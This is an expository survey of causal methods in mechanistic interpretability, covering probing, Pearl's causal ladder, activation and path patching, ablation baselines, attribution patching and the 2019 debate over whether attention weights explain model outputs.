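# Causal Methods in Mechanistic Interpretability and the Inference from Representation to Behaviour

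## Representations, behaviour and three kinds of evidence

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by what happens inside it. Today it mainly studies language models, which are trained to predict the next piece of a text and are the basis of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers write the training procedure, but the network learns its computation during training. Anyone with access to the network can read every number in that computation, but this doesn't explain why the model refused one request and granted another. Researchers therefore change some of the numbers while the network runs and observe the effect on its output. They disagree about how much these experiments establish, and much of the disagreement arises because a network's internal states can carry information that its outputs don't depend on.

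### How a transformer predicts the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the usual way of describing their insides comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Take the text "The Eiffel Tower is in". The model splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one. A vector here is a list of numbers, some hundreds long in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running total that the model keeps at each token position. Every layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. In the notation of a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out some rescaling steps, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

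$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the initial vector and the other terms are the contributions of the attention layers and the MLP layers so far. Because layers only add, whatever one of them writes stays in the stream until a later layer writes something that cancels it. Information can therefore sit at a position for many layers after the last point at which it mattered.

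Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several heads that run in parallel, and the work of a head falls into two separable parts. Its query and key matrices produce the attention pattern: for each position, a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, adding up to one. Its value and output matrices fix what the head copies from those positions and in what form it writes the copy. If $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, then the head adds this to the stream at position $i$:

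$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

A plot of an attention pattern shows only $A$ from that formula. Suppose a head at "in" puts nearly all its weight on "Tower". The plot would look the same whether $W_V$ and $W_O$ carried over the building's location, the noun's grammatical number or almost nothing.

An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, passes each number in the result through a simple nonlinear function (a common one turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The numbers in the middle are the neurons, and a layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability,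 and if training has gone well, the highest logit here belongs to "Paris".

### Concepts spread over many neurons

An activation is the set of numbers that some part of the network produces while processing one input. A representation is a pattern of activations that carries information about something, whether or not the network uses that information. Many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, and a concept often corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons.

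One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by having features share dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with three colours in two dimensions. Red is at $(1, 0)$, green at $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and blue at $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, and any other colour is the sum of these vectors, weighted by how much red, green and blue it contains. Each coordinate therefore depends on more than one colour, and different colours can land on the same point. For example, a dark red made of one third red alone is at $(\tfrac13, 0)$, and so is a salmon pink made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue. If no colour may contain more than two of the three ingredients, no two colours share a point. Similarly, a network can store a great many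 features if only a few are active on any one input.

Barez and colleagues still count superposition as a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can come to respond to several concepts without it. Whatever the explanation, switching off such a neuron affects all the concepts it responds to, just as setting the first colour coordinate to zero to delete red also alters every green and every blue.

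### Present is not the same as used

Explaining a behaviour by a representation requires two inferences. The first is what the activations encode about the text. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text from the activations. The second, which a good probe result does not establish, is whether and how the rest of the network depends on that property.

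In a simple example from *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks (older designs than the transformer) to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only training pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still tell past from present in these networks' sentence vectors 78 to 83% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, about as well as on networks trained with mixed tenses. Most of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. On networks that started with random word vectors, probes were right only 60 to 63% of the time.

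That experiment shows that a property can be readable without being needed. It leaves open whether the network uses the property anyway, which can be tested by removing it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this in BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear probe, deleted the direction it relied on, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated until no probe could beat always guessing the most common answer. Probes on the last layer identified whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. Deleting this property moved BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.0% to 94.2%. Fine-grained part of speech was about equally readable, at 90%, but deleting it reduced word-prediction accuracy to 12%.

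Erasing part of speech removed 585 directions, and erasing 585 random directions also lowered accuracy, to 56%, so much of the collapse comes from removing that many directions, whichever they are. The result for phrases covers only the end of the network, and earlier layers may well have already used phrase boundaries. Even so, erasing the two properties had very different effects, although their probe scores were similar.

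The gap persists in newer models. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) followed six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, through training. By step 1,000 of 143,000, a probe could read the target variable almost perfectly at every size, while the largest model's own answers were still close to chance. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, adding the probe's direction to the activations had no more effect than adding random vectors of equal size. In four of the other five, it made the answers worse. This null result covers only one direction at one site, so some other edit might have worked.

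Models can also use a representation to different degrees. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split what a truthfulness probe reads in the model Gemma-2-9B into features, using a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary). On held-out statements, 12% of the model's true-or-false answers flipped when they removed features that the probe weights heavily and that the answer is also sensitive to. Removing an equal number that only the probe weights heavily flipped 8.5%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Some of the difference between 12% and 8.5% is expected, because the first set was chosen for the answer's sensitivity to it. The features that only the probe weights heavily still affected the answers, flipping more than eight times as many as random features did.

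### Three rungs of causal evidence

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions onto a three-rung ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on the next. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to interpretability, using the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request.

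At the lowest level of evidence, a researcher only observes. She collects prompts, records the activations $h$ at some layer, and notes whether the model refused ($y = 1$) or complied ($y = 0$). If knowing $h$ improves the prediction of $y$, so that $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$, she may conclude that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. For example, an earlier layer could have detected an alarming word, and that word could be causing both the recorded activations and the refusal by separate routes.

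An intervention avoids this problem because the experimenter sets the value of $h$ herself. She replaces it with a chosen $\tilde h$, runs the rest of the network, and compares the refusal rate with the ordinary one. Pearl's notation for the result is $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$. If refusals go up, intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions she tested. This does not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, since other routes through the network might produce refusals equally well. It also does not show that the effect would hold for new jailbreaks, the prompts people devise to get around a model's refusals.

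The top rung concerns what would have happened on a single occasion. For example, if a model complied with a prompt it should have refused, we can ask whether it would have refused had its activations at a given layer been $\tilde h$. An average effect cannot answer this, because an edit that raises the overall refusal rate may still turn some refusals into compliance. Pearl's method is to infer the background conditions from what actually happened, change the one variable, and work out the consequences with those conditions held fixed. Even a sound answer applies only to that run, and extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions.

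Joshi and colleagues hold that the standard experiment of swapping in an activation from another run (activation patching) performs only the middle step of this recipe, and so stays on the second rung. That seems too strict for claims about the activations themselves. A transformer's forward pass is deterministic, apart from any random draw when it picks a token, so rerunning the same prompt with one activation changed keeps everything upstream as it was and produces the output that would have followed. Their objection is stronger for claims about concepts. Testing the claim "Had the model recognised the request as harmful, it would have refused" requires knowing which activations make up the recognition and what else would have changed along with them.

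It is often unclear which of the three kinds of evidence supports a published claim. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half can be read as stronger than their evidence. The count depends on reading verbs such as "encodes" as causal, and they acknowledge that many writers may use such words only by convention.

### Full access, and what it leaves open

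All this should be easy by the standards of other sciences. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) compares neural networks with the weather, brains and economies, which also consist of huge numbers of small interacting parts. But researchers can read and overwrite any activation in a network and rerun the same input as often as they like, whereas nobody can set one neuron in a living brain to an exact value and replay the same second of thought.

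Geiger and colleagues observe that, in a sense, all the low-level causal facts about a network are already known, because the weights and the arithmetic account for every output. Researchers still need a shorter description in terms a person can follow, and complete access to the network does not determine which terms to use. For example, one could rotate the residual stream's coordinate system, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and obtain a network with identical behaviour in which each individual coordinate means something different. The candidate variables for such a description therefore include neurons, heads, whole layers, and directions or larger subspaces that cut across all of these. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the field, treats the choice among them as an open problem. Success with one candidate does not exclude the others. Barez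 and colleagues point out that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusal may be only one of several structures through which the model represents refusal.

Researchers disagree about which variables to use in explaining a network's behaviour. Some treat attention patterns and probe results as fairly direct accounts of what the network is doing. Others use interventions to trace a behaviour to particular heads and layers, or look for causes in variables spread across many components. Researchers have also long argued over whether neurons or learned features are the better unit. Some want stated assumptions under which the evidence would allow only one answer, while others accept methods that work in practice. They disagree most sharply over whether the place where an intervention works is where the network holds the information, and whether interventions push a network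 into states it would never reach by itself. They also have not settled whether the evidence ever singles out one mechanism, or whether a finding from one set of prompts holds for others.

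## How an intervention on internal activations works

Overwriting an activation partway through a run takes a few lines of code. Choosing the replacement value is harder, because that choice can determine whether a component looks essential or irrelevant.

### Patching one activation

The standard method, activation patching, takes the replacement from the same network's run on a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a well-informed model completes with "Paris" and "Rome". The prompts differ only in the landmark. Ideally they also have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other. The experiment takes three runs:

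1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt and she records the output. Nothing is wrong with this prompt, but it doesn't produce the answer she is studying.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen activation, for example the output of one MLP layer at the last token of the landmark's name, she overwrites it with the saved Eiffel Tower value. The network computes everything downstream from there as usual.

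She then needs a number for how far the answer moved. A common choice is the logit difference, the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Suppose (these numbers are invented) that it is +4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and +2 in the patched run. The share of the difference that the patch recovered is

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2-(-4)}{4-(-4)} = 75\%$$

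Repeating the third run for every layer and position shows which activations matter. The shares need not add up to 100%, because if one layer passes the landmark's identity to the next, patching either layer may recover most of the difference.

In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) ran the same experiment on a real model. They copied the state at "Tower" in layer 20 into a run on a Colosseum prompt, and the answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". When they converted that state directly into vocabulary scores, "France" came first and "Paris" third, so the word easiest to read from the state was not the answer it produced.

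A patch can only detect components whose activations differ between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines which components the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) pairs "The Colosseum is in" with several other prompts. Patching from a prompt about the Louvre can detect components that process the landmark's identity. Patching from an Italian translation can detect those that process the language, and changing "city of" to "country of" can detect those that process which fact about the landmark to retrieve. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" misses any component that only registers that the answer should be a country, even if the model depends heavily on it.

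### Total, direct and indirect effects

The theory behind patching comes from mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. In the textbook example, a drug acts on a disease but also causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin, and the aspirin affects the disease too. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, defined how much of the drug's effect passes through the aspirin and how much does not. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this analysis to language models, with a model component in the role of the aspirin.

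Their subject was gender bias in GPT-2. Given "The nurse said that", the model assigned 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio $y$ of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse" the ratio rose to about 13.1. Write $y_{\text{null}}$ for the ratio on the original prompt $u$, $y_{\text{set}}$ for the ratio after the change of word, and $z$ for the activation of the component under study. The three effects, averaged over prompts, are

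$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{y_{\text{set}}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1\right]$$

$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{y_{\text{set},\,z_{\text{null}}(u)}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1\right]$$

$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{y_{\text{null},\,z_{\text{set}}(u)}(u)}{y_{\text{null}}(u)} - 1\right]$$

The total effect (TE) is the change in the model's output when "man" replaces "nurse" in the prompt, about 93 in the nurse example. The natural direct effect (NDE) is the change when the prompt uses "man" but the component keeps its "nurse" value. "Direct" here covers every route that avoids this one component, including routes through hundreds of others. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the change when the prompt still uses "nurse" and only the component takes its "man" value. Activation patching is a newer name for this last intervention.

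Pearl's original definitions use differences instead of ratios, and they fit the landmark example more easily. The total effect of switching from the Colosseum to the Eiffel Tower is 8, from −4 to +4. The indirect effect through the patched component is 6, from −4 to +2. Measuring the direct effect takes one more run, on the Eiffel Tower prompt with the component held at its Colosseum value. If that run gives −2, the direct effect is 2, and the two parts add up to 8. But if it gives +3, which is also possible, the direct effect is 7 and the sum is 13, more than the total effect of 8.

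The parts add up when changing the component has the same effect under either prompt:

$$y_{\text{set}} - y_{\text{set},\,z_{\text{null}}} = y_{\text{null},\,z_{\text{set}}} - y_{\text{null}}$$

Linear models always meet this condition. It fails when the component interacts with the rest of the input. For example, a drug might work only when taken with aspirin, and a patient might take aspirin only when given the drug. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the direct and indirect effects are both zero, yet the treatment cures the patient.

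Transformers are far from linear, but Vig and colleagues found that the condition roughly held for attention weights in GPT-2 small. Plotting one side of the equation against the other gave a slope of 1.04, with considerable scatter ($R^2 = 0.78$). Across the GPT-2 models, the sum of the effects of separate heads was also within about 11% of the effect of changing all the heads at once.

Single coordinates of the hidden state, which Vig and colleagues call neurons, behaved very differently. In GPT-2 small, their separate effects added up to 4.0, while changing all of them together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues interpret this as neurons reinforcing one another, but some of the gap comes from measuring effects as the proportional change in a ratio. Two edits that each double the ratio score 1 apiece, but together they quadruple it and score 3, even if neither changes the other's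 effect on the logits.

### Restoring and removing

The example so far put a clean activation into a corrupted run to see whether the behaviour came back. Researchers also do the opposite and put a corrupted activation into a clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first method "denoising" and the second "noising", and warn that neither result implies the other.

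Restoring part of a network and removing it can give different results. Suppose parts A and B both respond to the Eiffel Tower, and a third part outputs "Paris" if *either* of them is active. In the corrupted run both are off, so restoring A alone fully recovers "Paris". In the clean run both are on, so removing A changes nothing because B is still active. Now suppose the third part needs *both* A and B. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run has no effect because B is still off, but removing A alone in the clean run prevents the output "Paris".

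| How A and B combine | Restore A alone | Remove A alone | Direct plus indirect effect, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 100% recovered | Nothing lost | 200% |
| Both needed | Nothing recovered | 100% lost | 0% |
| Each adds half | 50% recovered | 50% lost | 100% |

The last column shows that this is the additivity problem again. In the equation above, the left side is the loss from removing a component and the right side is the gain from restoring it. When the two experiments give different results for a component, the direct and indirect effects through it cannot add up to the total.

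Both arrangements occur in real models. Some attention heads become active only when an earlier head fails, and this form of self-repair makes the pair behave like an either-or network. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups replace about 70% of the lost contribution to the logits, so removing the original head would show only about 30% of what it normally contributes. The both-needed pattern can occur when a later head depends on an earlier one.

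Another complication with restoring a late component is that its saved activation already contains the results of everything upstream. In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back the whole behaviour, even though the neuron would have had nothing to combine without the head. Removal finds the head, the neuron and both words, whereas restoration finds a cross-section of the mechanism that is sufficient to produce the answer and can miss everything upstream of it. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore proposes running both experiments and combining the components they find.

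### What replaces a removed activation

In ablation, the researcher replaces a component's output with a value meant to carry no information about the current input. This doesn't require a second prompt, and several replacement values are possible. A hypothetical neuron might have an activation of 9 on half of all prompts and 11 on the other half. All of its information would be in the difference between 9 and 11.

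Zero ablation sets the neuron to 0. This deletes both the information and a constant of about 10 that later layers received throughout training, so the output may collapse even if nothing uses the difference between 9 and 11. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments, acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, and repeats them with averages instead. Mean ablation would set the neuron to 10, which preserves the constant but is still a value this neuron never takes.

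Resampling ablation replaces the neuron's value with its value on another, randomly drawn input, which will be 9 or 11. The neuron really produces both values, but half of the draws match the original, and the researcher has to average over many draws. If the other input is instead a matched corrupted prompt, resampling is the same as removal by activation patching. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) prefers values from other inputs, citing the argument that zeros and averages take a model too far from activations it could actually have. Resampled values may also be inconsistent with the other activations in the run, and researchers disagree about whether that matters.

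*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes another replacement value, the constant that minimises the model's loss. If a component still looks important under this test, a badly chosen constant can't be the reason. The test is also biased towards finding components unimportant, because the constant is fitted to compensate for their removal. For ordinary mean ablation, the paper computes a separate average for each token position over 20,000 samples, because a single average for all positions would also erase information about position.

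### Following one path

Patching a component changes everything downstream that reads from it. Patching head A therefore can't show whether it affects the output directly or only through head B. Path patching isolates one of these routes.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain it on a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its result to a running total. Written out in full, with a separate label for each place where the input $x$ enters, the output is

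$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

In an ordinary run, all four copies of $x$ are the same. To test whether $f_1$ depends on what $f_0$ computes, the researcher feeds the second prompt into $x_3$ only. $f_1$ then receives the output of $f_0$ for the second prompt, while the output of $f_0$ that goes directly to the final sum still comes from the first. If the model's output stays the same, the path from $f_0$ through $f_1$ doesn't matter for this pair of prompts. Pearl had defined such path-specific effects for causal models in general.

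In a full transformer, copying the input for every path would be unmanageable. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) gets the same result with extra runs on GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "Mary and John arrived, and John gave a book to", where the right next word is "Mary". One run changes the sending head and freezes every other head at its original value. The researchers record what the receiving component computes in that run, then insert only this value in a final run. The MLP layers in between are not frozen, so a "direct" path from one head to another can still pass through them.

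Path patching can also test a whole explanation. The researcher lists the paths that it counts as important, feeds unrelated text into all the others, and checks how far the output moves. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score this as

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change with only the unimportant paths altered}}{\text{average change in the baseline}}$$

where the baseline is an explanation that leaves out the mechanism altogether. They applied it to a small model's habit of repeating what followed an earlier occurrence of the same token. In the simplest account, one head labels each token with the token before it, and a later head uses the labels to find the right place and copy from it. The attention patterns of the heads involved fitted this account, but its paths explained only 28.2% of the effect. Adding routes in which first-layer heads pass on a token's own identity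 raised that to 48.6%. The attention patterns had therefore suggested a plausible mechanism while leaving out paths that carried much of the effect.

Freezing attention weights can also measure how much of an effect depends on changes in attention patterns. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching a whole state kept 0.90 of its effect when the attention weights stayed fixed. In those experiments, most of the effect came from changes in what the heads and other components passed on, and much less from changes in where the heads attended.

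### The gradient shortcut

Exact patching needs one run of the model for each activation tested. That is cheap for a few hundred heads, but Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in a 70-billion-parameter model reading a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once from the slope of the metric. If $M$ is the metric, $a$ the current activation and $a'$ its replacement, then

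$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a)^{\top}\, \nabla_a M(a)$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M(a)$ is the rate at which the metric changes with each number in the activation. Two forward passes give $a$ and $a'$, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every component in the model. The estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly between the two activations, so it is inaccurate where the change is nonlinear.

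Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching can miss an important component in two ways. The first occurs when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, where the slope is nearly flat. Suppose a head gives a token a weight of 0.9997 and the patch would lower the score behind that weight by 10 (these numbers are invented). Based on the slope, the weight should fall by about 0.003, but it would actually fall to about 0.13. The second occurs when a component's effects nearly cancel. If a component adds 10 by one route and subtracts 9 by another, its true effect is 1. Overestimating the negative route by a tenth gives 9.9, which shrinks the estimated effect to 0.1. Kramár and colleagues recalculate the attention weights exactly to fix the first problem, and block the gradient at one layer at a time to break up the cancellations. They also recommend checking the highest-scoring components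 with real patches to identify false positives.

The estimates can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared them with the effects of real patches on individual connections. The correlation was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to how the network downstream responds. With $\delta = a' - a$, the error is

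$$\tfrac12\, \delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{smaller terms}$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the metric and so measures how much the network bends. They found this overall curvature to be 2 to 66 times the curvature at the patched component, with almost no correlation between the two (0.04). This is compatible with the flat attention weights. Kramár and colleagues saw that problem mainly in queries and keys, which feed straight into the attention calculation, whereas Zhang and Wang patched the outputs of heads and neurons in MLP layers, which meet most of the network's bends later on.

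The extra term costs one more backward pass, and splitting a large patch into several small steps reduces the remaining error further. Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Shortcut alone | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
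| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the right name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling a fact | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well for names in two of the three models but hardly helps for facts. The task may not be the only reason, because the factual prompts had a random token in place of a real one, which is a cruder change than swapping two names. Whatever the reason, an error of half the range is too large for ranking components by the shortcut alone. Even on the easy task in GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by real patching, 27th by the shortcut, and 12th after correction.

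*Whose Effect Is It?* suggests another remedy, which is to take the gradient halfway between the two activations instead of at the starting point. On sets that include each pair of prompts in both directions, the usual estimate's error was roughly twice the midpoint estimate's and had the opposite sign.

### How the corruption and the metric change the answer

When Zhang and Nanda compared methods in 2023, researchers were corrupting prompts in two ways. Some exchanged a word for a similar one, as with the two landmarks. Others, as in an influential study of factual recall, added large random numbers to the vectors for the subject's tokens. Zhang and Nanda tried both methods in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts. Random noise produced a clear peak of importance in the MLP layers around layer 16. The peak was far weaker with exchanged words, and across their settings it was two to five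 times as high with noise. On some arithmetic tasks, however, exchanged tokens gave the sharper result.

In the name-choosing task, noise apparently damaged the process for choosing a name as well as the information about which name to choose. Certain late attention heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Exchanging the names left this behaviour intact, and the heads attended to the other name instead. Under noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring a group of earlier heads that guide them recovered the full logit difference after an exchange of names, but only about half after noise.

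The choice of word to corrupt also mattered. Changing the second mention of the repeated name revealed at most one of three heads that write the answer, while changing the earlier names revealed all three with nearly every method.

Zhang and Nanda also questioned the practice of patching several adjacent layers at once. In the original factual-recall setting, the peak effect of a joint patch was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of separate patches, so a joint result is evidence about the whole group, not its middle layer. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) patched the connections between the vision-and-language part of a robot model and the part that controls movement. In MolmoBot, patching one connection moved the arm's path just over 50% of the way towards the other object, and patching three neighbouring connections moved it almost 70%.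 The researchers then trained a version with only those three of the 36 connections. It succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated trials, against 46.9% for the original, which is stronger evidence that the group matters than a peak in the patching results.

Zhang and Nanda recommended using the logit difference as the metric rather than the probability of the right answer. Probability can't fall below zero, so it can hide components that work against the right answer. In one of their tests, the corrupted prompt had already reduced that probability to 0.03, and they found a head using the logit difference that they missed using probability. The same change in a logit can also have very different effects on probability. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

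The logit difference also has a weakness, which Heimersheim and Nanda pointed out a year later. In the corrupted run, the logit for "Rome" is much higher than the one for "Paris". If a patch merely damages the model so that the two logits become equal, the difference moves from −4 to 0. The formula counts this as 50% recovery, although the patch has not restored any information about where the Eiffel Tower is. Checking the two logits separately reveals the error, because the logit for "Rome" has fallen while the one for "Paris" has not risen.

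## The view that attention maps and decoded information can be read directly

Researchers can plot attention weights or train a probe without intervening on the model. They run it as usual, record its internal activity and interpret the results. Many papers of the 2010s presented attention plots as explanations of a model's output, and by 2026 there were tools that turn an activation into a list of words or several paragraphs of prose. These methods all provide observational evidence, the bottom rung of Pearl's ladder, so a conclusion about causes needs further support.

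### Why reading is attractive

Attention weights have an advantage over many other explanations because they are part of the network's computation. Some explanation methods fit a simpler model to a network's behaviour after training, and that model can be inaccurate. An attention weight is the number by which a head multiplies what it copies from a position, so if the weight is zero, the head copies nothing from that position.

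Many attention patterns also follow recognisable rules. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes heads that link verbs to their objects, such as "baked" to "cake", and heads that link pronouns to the people they refer to, such as "her" to "lawyer". No engineer assigned these roles, so a head that performs one of them consistently has presumably learned it because it helps with prediction.

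A similar argument applies to probes, which can recover parts of speech, phrase boundaries and whether a statement is true. Training only rewards better predictions, so a network should devote little of its limited capacity to information it never uses. This makes it more likely that the network uses the information a probe recovers, but does not prove it. The networks that Ravichander and colleagues trained encoded verb tense mainly because their initial word vectors already did. A network can also encode a property as a by-product of computing something else.

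### A large weight can have a small effect

A head at position $i$ adds $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$ to the residual stream. To see what this does to one answer, let $u$ be the direction in the stream that raises the logit for "Paris". Leaving out the final rescaling and anything that later layers do with the result, the head changes that logit by

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, c_j, \qquad c_j = u^{\top} W_O W_V\, x_j$$

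The attention pattern contains only the weights $A_{ij}$, while the effect also depends on $c_j$. If the head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and that token's $c_j$ is 0.1, the token adds 0.09 to the logit. Another token with a weight of 0.1 and a $c_j$ of 5 adds 0.5, more than five times as much.

*Order in the Court* (2021) lists several proposed corrections, one of which is to account for the size of the vector that the head copies. This partial remedy identifies tokens that receive a lot of attention but contribute almost nothing. It can still mislead, because a long vector may affect the verb's grammatical number without changing how strongly the model predicts "Paris".

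The vector $x_j$ also stops representing only one word after the first layer. By the middle of the network, earlier heads may have copied "Eiffel" into the position of "Tower", and information about the landmark may have reached "is" as well. A late head can then depend on "Eiffel" while putting no attention weight on its position.

Nor does a pattern reveal why the head attended where it did. Each weight comes from a score that compares a query vector $q_i$ at the receiving position with a key vector $k_j$ at the source:

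$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^{\top} k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

where $d$ is the length of these vectors. Because the weights have to add up to one, a token can lose attention when its own score falls or when another token's score rises. The score itself sums over everything in the two vectors, so a plot can't show which property of "Tower" attracted the head.

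### The attention debate of 2019

The best-known dispute about reading attention concerned an older and simpler design. A recurrent network, typically an LSTM, read a text word by word in both directions and produced one vector, or state, for each word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of these states, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. Researchers coloured each word by its weight and took the darkest words to be the reasons for the prediction.

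Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention shows which words matter to a model's output in text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient (how sensitive the output was to a small change in the word), and by how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For recurrent networks, the average $\tau$ between attention and gradients ranged from −0.02 to 0.49 across datasets and classes.

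They then changed the weights and kept the states fixed. In one negative film review, the network attended strongly to "waste". Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the prediction by 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. A search also found weights that favoured "was" instead and gave effectively the same prediction. For many texts in the other datasets, the search found very different weights that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes. When the patient had the disease, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few words revealed the diagnosis.

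In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set an item's attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In networks that attended to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. Serrano and Smith also removed items one after another until the decision changed, ordering them either by attention weight or by gradient. In every model with an encoder (the part that mixes information between words before the attention layer), the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did.

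The encoder seems to be a large part of the problem. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, the agreement between attention and gradients rose to between 0.50 and 0.79. When Serrano and Smith left the encoder out, it took far fewer removals to change a decision, and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. A recurrent encoder apparently spreads the evidence from a few informative words across the states of many others, so the weight on a state is a poor guide to the importance of the word at that position, and removing one state leaves the same evidence available in others. Neither paper tested transformers, but the same problem should arise there because every attention layer mixes positions again.

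Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace reported but objected to their search for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. An average film review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so many weightings are bound to give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought that attention could be an explanation without being the only one.

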